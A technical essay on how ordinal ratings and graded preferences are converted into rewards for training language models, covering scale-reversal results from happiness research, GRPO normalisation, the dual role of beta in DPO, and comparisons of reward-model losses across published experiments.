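Economists have debated this problem mostly in relation to happiness surveys. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) examined nine prominent research areas and reported that plausible transformations of the scale reversed the standard results in all of them. The areas included the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the claim that happiness is U-shaped over the life course.

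Their argument also applies to threshold models, which makes it more troubling than a complaint about digits. Suppose such a model finds that the happiness of two groups follows normal curves with different means and different spreads. Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), which contains the detailed results, shows that bending the scale exponentially can always reverse the order of the means. The amount of bending required is

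c = 2(μ_1 − μ_2)/(σ_2² − σ_1²)

where μ and σ are each group's mean and standard deviation, and a negative c means stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top. Only exactly equal spreads rule out a reversal, and a statistical test can fail to reject equality but never establish it.

One of the nine cases is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not report more happiness as the country grew richer. Between 1973 and 2006, as income per person rose, the share of people who called themselves "very happy" fell, but so did the share who were "not too happy". Whether average happiness rose or fell with income therefore depends on how much weight each shift gets. Bond and Lang found that the relationship turned positive at a c of about −0.68. At that value, each unit of happiness (the width of the middle category, "pretty happy") counts about half as much as the unit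 below it. For the positive relationship to be statistically significant at the 5% level, each unit had to count only about a tenth as much as the one below.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reanalysed the same case by rescoring the three answers directly. The trend changed sign when the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" was 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But no scoring made the positive trend significant, even one that treated the top two answers as identical. They attribute the different result mainly to Bond and Lang's method, which also lets happiness vary with income within each answer category. The survey answers contain no direct evidence of such variation.

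Kaiser and Vendrik reply more broadly that a reversal requires both an effect that pushes people up on one part of the scale and down on another, and respondents who use the scale very unevenly. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every standard demographic variable.

### How often plausible spacing matters

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,522 estimated coefficients, and searched for the least uneven scoring that would reverse the sign of each coefficient.

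To find out which scorings are plausible, they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to position sliders to show how far apart the points on an 11-point life satisfaction scale seemed to them. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the adjustments for inattention and effort. Most estimates from other methods were slightly lower. One of those methods compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

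About 60% of the coefficients change sign under some order-preserving scoring, but only 25% do under a scoring with a plausible C. Of the estimates the papers based their conclusions on, those significant at the 5% level almost never change sign under plausible spacing. This is the best evidence for the view that mild departures from equal spacing seldom matter. Even the 25% is a worst case, because the search picks the most damaging uneven scoring for each estimate. Real respondents with the same C would space the categories in one particular way, usually a less damaging one.

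However, about 85% of the main estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under some plausible scoring. Ratios between effects also change with the scoring. Across nine studies, the average effect of unemployment on wellbeing ranges from two to five times the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income. In a separate example with 1.2 million American respondents, the extra income needed to offset unemployment is $226,000 a year with equal spacing, and anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 with a C of up to 0.20.

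For AI evaluation, this suggests that a large difference between two models usually keeps its sign, while a narrow lead may reverse. Claims about size, such as that one training method helps twice as much as another, are the least safe. The comparison with surveys is limited because the slider evidence comes from people describing how they use an 11-point scale, and Kaiser and Vendrik note that departures from equal spacing seem larger with only three options. We also have no comparable evidence that AI judges space their ratings evenly, and this is worth checking because they give most responses the same few ratings.

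Evaluators can do that check with little extra work by publishing the share of ratings above each cut point alongside the average. Readers can then see whether one model leads at every cut point and, if not, how uneven the spacing between ratings would need to be to change the ranking.

### Equal spacing and unequal spread

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, object more strongly to averaging the digits. They surveyed articles that mentioned Likert ratings in three leading psychology journals, and every one that analysed ordinal data treated the digits as measurements on an equal-interval scale. They show that this can produce false differences, miss real ones and put two averages in the wrong order. A 2018 post on Kruschke's blog, also titled *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, gives an example with ratings of two films. The digits and a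 threshold model strongly supported opposite conclusions, and the threshold model fitted the ratings much better.

Differences in spread can cause such errors. With the thresholds from the worked example, suppose impressions of a steady model's responses have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while an erratic model's have a standard deviation of 1.5:

| Model | Mean impression | Standard deviation | Average rating |
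|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.25 |
| Erratic, equally good on average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.95 |
| Erratic, better on average | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.09 |

The erratic model gets a lower average rating even when its mean impression is higher. Its best responses lie far above the top threshold but still get only a 5, while its failures are rated several points lower. Collecting more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this error. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ratings of this kind doesn't solve the problem.

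A threshold model avoids the error if it estimates a separate spread for each model, and it then puts the better, erratic model ahead by 0.2. But Bond and Lang's formula gives a c of −0.25 for this pair. This means the steady model wins again if each unit of quality is worth about 22% less than the unit below it. Many developers might accept that valuation, since turning a bad answer into a decent one often helps users more than turning a good answer into an excellent one.

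Actual choices between responses can show which scale is right for predicting preferences, but happiness surveys offer no obvious way to determine the right scale. Whether a developer should *maximise* the average on that preference scale is the question about importance raised earlier.

### Which uses need which information

Not every use of ratings depends on their spacing. An evaluator or developer needs the following:

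| Use | Order | Spacing | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses, each with one score | Yes | No | No |
| Labelling responses "chosen" and "rejected" | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking models by median rating | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking models by average rating | Yes | Yes | Must be the same for all prompts |
| Comparing the sizes of two improvements | Yes | Yes | Must be the same for all prompts |
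| Estimating preference probabilities or soft labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model | Yes | Yes | Yes, relative to the penalty |

Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the scores, but when each score is an average of several ratings, the spacing between rating levels can change that order. Suppose two raters give response A a 5 and a 3, and both give response B a 4. Averaging the raw ratings produces a tie. Averaging the normal-curve positions puts A ahead, 0.29 to 0.13, while averaging the long-tailed positions puts B ahead, 0.38 to 0.23. Spacing also matters when the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by a minimum gap.

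**Averaging over prompts or raters.** The median avoids the spacing problem because it depends only on order. X's median is 4 and Y's is 3, whatever the spacing between categories. But the median can be too crude for comparing models. If Y's share of 5s rose from 45% to 51%, its median would jump from 3 to 5. An average would change gradually, but it requires an assumption about spacing. It also needs the same unit on every prompt, as discussed earlier.

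**Reinforcement learning.** Developers usually train a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a frozen reference copy. A common objective is

average reward − λ · KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and λ sets the price of moving. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. In both cases, a given movement away from the reference becomes half as expensive relative to what it earns.

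The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose responses A and B, rated 5 and 3, are equally likely under the reference model, and λ is 0.5. The first four conversions in the opening example all rank A above B, but their reward gaps range from 0.51 to 2.46. Depending on the conversion, the trained model would choose A 73%, 90%, 98% or 99% of the time when it writes one of these two responses.

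In practice, a developer tunes λ until the results look right, which corrects for a unit that is wrong by the same factor everywhere but not for one that varies between kinds of prompts. If careful raters judged the coding answers and careless ones judged the poems, the same improvement in quality might appear as a reward gap of 2 for code and 0.5 for poems. With λ at 0.5, if two responses were equally likely before training, the trained model would choose the better one 98% of the time for code and 73% for poems.

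### Normalising rewards within a group

Some methods remove the unit before training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore doesn't affect training.

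The relative spacing within the group remains. For four responses rated 3, 4, 4 and 5, the normalised rewards are:

| Scoring | Rated 3 | Each rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Normal pool | −1.29 | −0.11 | 1.52 |
| Long-tailed pool | −1.56 | 0.17 | 1.22 |

When the reward uses the digits, it neither encourages nor discourages the responses rated 4. It slightly discourages them when it uses the normal-curve positions and encourages them when it uses the long-tailed positions.

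If a group contains only two different ratings, the spacing between them has no effect after standardization. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5 become −0.58 three times and 1.73 once under every scoring, and so do ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5. This protects training from a badly chosen scale, but it also erases a real difference, because a slight improvement on an already good answer is rewarded as much as the only acceptable answer in a group with three terrible ones. Standardization also amplifies noise when all the responses are about equally good. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps large improvements larger than small ones, but the result then depends on the unit.

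### The two roles of β in DPO

DPO has no separate reward, so the unit is hidden in its coefficient β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, sets out where it goes. At the best solution of the penalised objective, the reward gap between two responses is λ · h, where h is the difference between their log-ratios, the bracketed term in the DPO formula. If annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with noise of size s, then

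P(A over B) = σ(λ · h / s)

so β = λ/s, the penalty divided by the annotators' noise. The usual formulation sets s to 1 and leaves it out. Preference data alone can't separate the two quantities, so choosing a value for β amounts to assuming a ratio. If a project replaces its annotators with ones who are half as noisy on the same quality scale, keeping the same penalty means doubling β.

β also affects how fast the model learns. The pull on h from one pair is

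β · σ(−β · h)

which equals β/2 at the start of training, when h is zero. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 is supposed to loosen the hold of the reference model, but it also makes the first steps ten times smaller. Kruzhilov confirmed this in training runs, where the initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

The two effects work against each other. If training effectively stops once the pull falls below some small value t, it ends at

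h = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1)

provided β is greater than 2t. Below that, the pull is too weak from the start and the model hardly moves. Above it, h rises to a peak when β is about 4.6 times t and then falls. With t at 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, the formula gives these values:

| β | Final h, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% |
| 0.002 | 91% |
| 0.0028 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 59% |
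| 0.1 | 11% |

Kruzhilov found the same pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. The model's divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it barely moved at the smallest setting.

These runs used plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the steps and partly hide the effect until β is very small. In Kruzhilov's setting, the β values of 0.1 and 0.5 from the Zephyr and LLM-jp-4 projects would lie far beyond the peak, in the range where a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as developers usually assume.

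Comparing losses between runs is a more practical danger. The DPO loss depends only on the product β · h, so a run with half the β and twice the h of another has the same loss. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, had nearly identical validation losses, but one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's. A developer who tests several conversions and adjusts β for each can't use the loss to choose between them.

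Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−β·h)) / 2 )

This has the same best solution as ordinary DPO, but the initial pull is ½ for any β. The learning rate then controls the speed of training, and β controls only how soon the pull fades as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the change produces better models than ordinary DPO with a well-tuned learning rate.

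## How much trained models change with the conversion

A conversion can change a target reward gap severalfold but change the trained model little, because early stopping, tuning and the other training pairs also shape what the model learns. Researchers measure the effect by training the same model on the same data several times, varying only how the loss uses preference strength. Most of these experiments start from graded comparisons rather than ratings, and many train only a reward model.

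### Six losses on the same labels

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets of graded comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For each combination they tried six losses. Three use hand-set margins, weights or soft labels, and the other three learn thresholds from the data. They then tested how often each reward model gave the better of two responses the higher reward. On the RewardBench benchmark, where guessing scores 50%, the averages over four categories were:

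| Model and data | Margin | Weights | Soft labels | Ordinal, symmetric | Ordinal, asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
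| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Mean | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

The order of the losses changes from row to row, so the 12-point gap between the best and the worst in the first row makes the choice of loss look more decisive than it is. On HelpSteer2, the best hand-set method is margins for Llama, weights for Mistral and soft labels for Zephyr. For Llama, soft labels come last on HelpSteer2 but a close second on HelpSteer3.

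The symmetric ordinal loss has the best results overall, leading in three of the six settings on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. Its mean on RM-Bench is 63.8, compared with 62.8 for margins and 62.0 for weights. On RewardBench, it leads weights by an average of just under 2 points, but the standard error across the six settings is 1.6, so chance could explain the difference. Its 3.1-point lead over margins on RewardBench is less likely to be due to chance (standard error 0.8), but on RM-Bench that lead is only 1.0 point, about the size of its standard error.

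Averaged across the rest of the table, mean scores differ by up to 4.7 points among the six losses and up to 4.6 among the three base models, and by 4.1 between the two datasets. Choosing a loss therefore mattered about as much as choosing between two similar base models.

The ordinal losses may also have had an advantage in tuning. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a search over the threshold penalty and the thresholds' learning rate, but they list no alternative margins, weights or soft labels. The main tables also have no row for the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show whether using preference strengths works better than ignoring them.

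### How noisy a single run is

Every score in the table comes from one training run with one random seed. A separate test gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with the symmetric loss after moving some of the labels up or down by one level. With 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the labels moved, the RewardBench averages were 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, against 84.3 for the original labels. Moving more labels should not improve the scores, so most of the differences are probably variation between runs. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. In the reasoning category, the scores ranged from 72.6 to 88.1.

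If that figure is typical, two single runs have to differ by more than 4 points before the difference is convincing. Few of the gaps between the symmetric loss and the best hand-set method are that large.

Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the stable scores in this test to the learned thresholds, which they say absorb systematic biases, but they moved labels up and down with equal probability, which leaves little bias to absorb. A one-level move also never turns a win for A into a win for B, because "about equal" lies between them. It turns half of the slight preferences into ties and gives the ties a random winner. The model's scores did not measurably drop, which suggests that accuracy on these benchmarks depends mostly on which response won the clearer comparisons and very little on the exact level of each label.

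Replacing labels completely at random did more harm. The RewardBench average fell to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 with half and 72.2 with three quarters. The soft-label loss also scored 72.2 on clean data, as the table's first row shows. Soft labels are unlikely to do as much damage as randomising three quarters of the labels, so an unlucky run or badly chosen settings seem a better explanation for its low score.

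### Smaller errors, or smaller units

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric loss with plain Bradley-Terry in one test, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The plain model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the ordinal model 282, or 35% fewer. They emphasize the size of the errors more than the number. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. The ordinal model's errors averaged 0.5, and the largest was about 2.5. They conclude that its mistakes fall on ambiguous pairs, which would make it safer for reinforcement learning.

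The two models' rewards are in different units, however, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. In training runs on HelpSteer3 with this penalty, held-out chosen responses got rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2, so typical gaps were only a few units. The plain model's rewards have no such constraint. Dividing them all by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.5 without changing any rankings.

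A fair test would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical score gap on the pairs it ranks correctly, or fit a temperature to each model's scores and compare the resulting probabilities. The reduction in the number of errors doesn't depend on the scores' units, but it also comes from one run of each method.

### Learning thresholds during training or afterwards

A cheaper alternative to ordinal training is to train a reward model with any loss, freeze it, and then fit thresholds to its reward gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two approaches by predicting the labels of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs on the scale from −3 to 3:

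| Method | Exact label | Within one level | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric ordinal loss | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

They conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards can't recover what joint training learns. But fitting them afterwards did suspiciously badly. According to Wang and colleagues, who collected the labels, 22% of the pairs have an overall label of 0 and another 33% have a slight preference either way. Always answering "about equal" would therefore be exactly right on about 22% of pairs and within one level on 55%, beating all three fitted models.

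This probably happened because the researchers fitted the thresholds on the training pairs. After five passes through the data, a reward model has partly memorised those pairs, so its score gaps on them differ from its gaps on new text. The margin model came within one level on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. It might have done much better with thresholds fitted to held-out pairs, as is done for a score temperature. The ordinal model also overfitted, getting 60.2% of labels exactly right in training and 29.7% in the test, but it clearly beat the constant guess.

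### A matched comparison on a larger model

Wang and colleagues had both ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses, so they could compare the two kinds of data as well as the losses. They used a much larger base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One reward model learned to predict the helpfulness rating directly by minimising the squared error, which treats the digits as equally spaced. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The models trained on graded comparisons scored:

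| Loss | Trained from the base model | Trained from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weights | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Predicting plain digits worked as well as training on comparisons alone with the best loss, and starting from the rating model improved results with every loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

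The weighted loss scored highest in both columns, by about a point. By contrast, when Afsharrad's team used Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, the weighted loss scored 4.5 points below the margin loss. The plain and margin losses had equal totals, but the margin model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 lower on reasoning.

A one-point lead is hard to interpret. With 2,985 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of at least half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each loss, and for each run they reported whichever of four checkpoints scored highest on RewardBench itself. This selection raises every method's score partly by chance, and not necessarily by the same amount. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, less than half a percent of the data, the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

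Other choices changed the score about as much as the loss did:

| Change to the best model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7 |
| Keeping pairs on which annotators disagreed widely | 92.7 |
| Also averaging all annotations instead of the three most similar | 92.3 |
| Taking the comparisons from rating gaps instead of direct judgments | 92.9 |

The last row comes closest to testing the conversion of ratings. Training the rating model further on rating gaps did not improve it, because the gaps contained no new information. Training it on direct comparisons improved it by 0.7 points.

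*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* similarly reports a smaller gain from quality labels than from a larger model. Adding "good", "normal" and "bad" labels to the training data raised the average over three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, while increasing the base model from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised it by 3.9. When the average included RewardBench, the labels slightly lowered it for three of the four model sizes.

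Meta's results were similar. In the tests for Llama 2, margins improved accuracy by about half a percentage point overall and by a little over a point on pairs labelled "significantly better". Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished as it scaled up the data.

### From reward models to language models

Better accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a better language model. Chittepu and colleagues compared versions of DPO on UltraFeedback over six random seeds, with no margin, a fixed margin, a margin equal to the gap between AI ratings, a weight equal to that gap, and their own margins learned from comparisons between pairs. The version that gave all preferences equal influence was best at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. It was about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline and also beat the version that used the rating gaps as margins.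 But the version that gave strong preferences more influence wrote better responses. Getting more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones can raise accuracy while lowering the quality of the text. When an AI annotator supplied the comparisons between pairs, the learned margins improved the text but not the accuracy.

Wang and colleagues carried three of their losses over to DPO on the 70B model. They tested the results on AlpacaEval, with a correction for response length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. In both, an AI judge compares the responses with those of a fixed baseline model:

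| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with margins | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO with weights | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| DPO, winners taken from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Models trained with the three DPO losses score within 0.7 points of one another on AlpacaEval, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7. A real difference smaller than about 4 points could therefore have gone undetected.

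The settings may explain part of the similarity. The best β for the margin and weighted versions was 0.001, so cancelling a margin of 3 would take a log-ratio difference of 3,000. Training on this scale hardly reaches that difference, so the margin continues to affect the loss throughout. Each pair's gradient is therefore scaled by a nearly constant factor of 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 times β for margins of 1, 2 and 3. As a result, a "much better" label counts only 1.3 times as much as a "slightly better" one, compared with three times as much in the weighted version.

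Taking the winners from the rating gaps made a much larger difference. The model trained on them scored 7.8 points lower on AlpacaEval (more than three standard errors) and 5.1 points lower on Arena-Hard than the model trained on direct, graded comparisons. The prompts and responses came from the same collection, and the amount of data was similar, since rating gaps supplied a winner for about 73% of pairs and direct comparisons for 78%. But the team had removed pairs with widely spread annotations from the direct comparisons, so part of the difference in scores may come from cleaner data. The experiment tests how winners are chosen but not the spacing between rating categories, because plain DPO ignores the size of the rating gap.

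The choice of training algorithm mattered most. The model trained with REINFORCE scored 32 points higher on Arena-Hard than the best DPO version, but its responses were about 45% longer, which may have helped it with the judge. Both reinforcement learning runs used the reward model trained with weights, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the conversion. Wang and colleagues also ran PPO with an older reward model trained on ratings, and the resulting model scored 38.2 on AlpacaEval and 49.3 on Arena-Hard. However, the older reward model had a different base model, and its PPO run had one round instead of two.

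### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether willingness-to-pay labels produce better language models than labels that record only which response won. Their version of DPO uses the same squared loss as their reward model, but replaces the reward gap with the scaled log-ratio difference.

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model they preferred overall. Training could only mix the two models in some proportion. Ordinary DPO roughly counts wins, so it favors the model that is better on two of the three prompts. With prices, a single large improvement can outweigh two small ones. Over 401 cases, the price version favored the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The whole difference comes from the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed. The experiment tested each labeler's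 prices against the same labeler's overall choice, so a wish to be consistent could have helped the price version.

The second experiment was a simulation in which an existing reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the gaps between the scores, and another only on which response scored higher. The model trained on gaps earned an average reward 50% higher, and after 2,000 steps it had already passed the level the other reached after more than 14,000. The advantage grew with the size of the gap. However, simulated labels have no errors, and the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what human labels would achieve.

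The third experiment used the 25,000 human prices:

| Test | Winners only | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response, held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Prices shifted the model from style to substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended, but both models were close to chance overall on held-out pairs. Whitfill and Slocum report almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, which is about 30 wins instead of 19 on 500 prompts. If each prompt counts as one win or loss, the difference is 1.5 standard errors.

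The label and the loss also changed together in the second and third experiments. Ordinary DPO uses a logistic loss, which keeps widening the gap between winners and losers, while the squared loss stops at a target gap. To separate the effects, a researcher could train with the squared loss and the same target for every pair. If that model did equally well, the preference intensities would not be the reason for the improvement.

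### A different β for each pair

A developer can also put the strength of a preference into β. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, had AI models judge how large the difference was in each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and how confident they were about it. The product of the two set that pair's β, from 0.03 for the weakest preferences to 0.3 for the strongest. They compared this with ordinary DPO, for which they tried three values of β, and with a control that drew each β at random from the same range. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates were:

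| Model | Before training | Random β | Ordinary DPO, best β | β from combined AI judgments | Best version of β from AI judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.0 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7 | – | 32.6 | – | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The best version beat ordinary DPO on two models and trailed it on the other two, always by less than 1.4 points. He and colleagues picked that version for each model by its AlpacaEval score, and the range of annotators and prompts gave them more options than the three settings they tried for ordinary DPO. The version that combines all annotators and prompts, which needs no such choice, scored slightly below ordinary DPO on all three models where they tested it. It still has some practical value because it came close without a separate search for β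 on each model.

It did beat random β values on all three, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. But random values spread evenly over the range may have a different average from those the AI judgments produced, and that difference alone could change the results.

The formula also works against its purpose late in training. At the start, a strong preference with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient weight of a weak one with β = 0.03, but its weight fades sooner. Once the log-ratio difference passes about 10, the weak preference has the larger weight, and at 20 its weight is 14 times as large. Strong preferences therefore separate faster at first but have a smaller target separation, whereas a margin would give them a larger one.

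The choice of training pairs affects scores about as much as the conversion does. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained an image question-answering model on pairs with the largest, random or smallest reward gaps, all above a fixed minimum. The average scores were 61.0, 60.8 and 60.0, respectively.

### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments converts one set of ratings in several ways, uses each version to train a model with reinforcement learning, and then has new people judge which model's responses they prefer. None compares equally spaced digits with category positions from a threshold model. Most of the evidence concerns loss functions for graded comparisons, in which annotators have already picked the better response.

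To fill this gap, researchers would need prompts for which people had both rated the responses and chosen between them. They could then train separate models on winners alone, on digits with a fitted score temperature, on fitted category positions, and on the direct choices. Each version should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the tuning should bring the trained models to about the same KL divergence from the reference model. Otherwise, a conversion that merely doubled every reward could look better or worse for reasons unrelated to preferences.

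It would also need a control for the shape of the loss. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) provides a good example. For each of four combinations of model and dataset, the researchers randomly reassigned their preference weights among responses to the same prompt ten times, keeping the set of weights the same. The real weights widened the model's preference for the favoured responses more than any of the forty reassignments did. The equivalent for graded labels is to keep the winner of each pair and shuffle the strengths among the pairs. The strengths add nothing if shuffled ones work as well as real ones.

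With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a one-point difference between methods needs about 18 runs of each to reach two standard errors, while a three-point difference needs two runs of each. The size of the test set matters as much. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, but getting a standard error of half a point on the difference between two models would take roughly 18,000 prompts if their errors were independent. Using the same prompts for both models reduces that number somewhat.

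The researchers could avoid much of this work by concentrating on cases where the conversions disagree. In the three-prompt experiment with prices, the two methods differed in only 12% of cases. For ratings, the informative prompts offer a choice between a safe 4 and a gamble on a 5 or a 3, because the wider a conversion makes the step from 4 to 5, the more it favours the gamble.

Researchers could start with a simulation in which the true reward is known. Kaufmann and colleagues designed one for reinforcement learning agents outside language. It uses the true reward to set the winner and strength of each preference, then adds noise that makes both less reliable. A version for ratings would turn the true reward into ratings using uneven thresholds and several simulated raters, then convert the ratings back. Researchers could then measure how much true reward is lost with each conversion,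 and how uneven the thresholds must be before that loss exceeds the variation between seeds.
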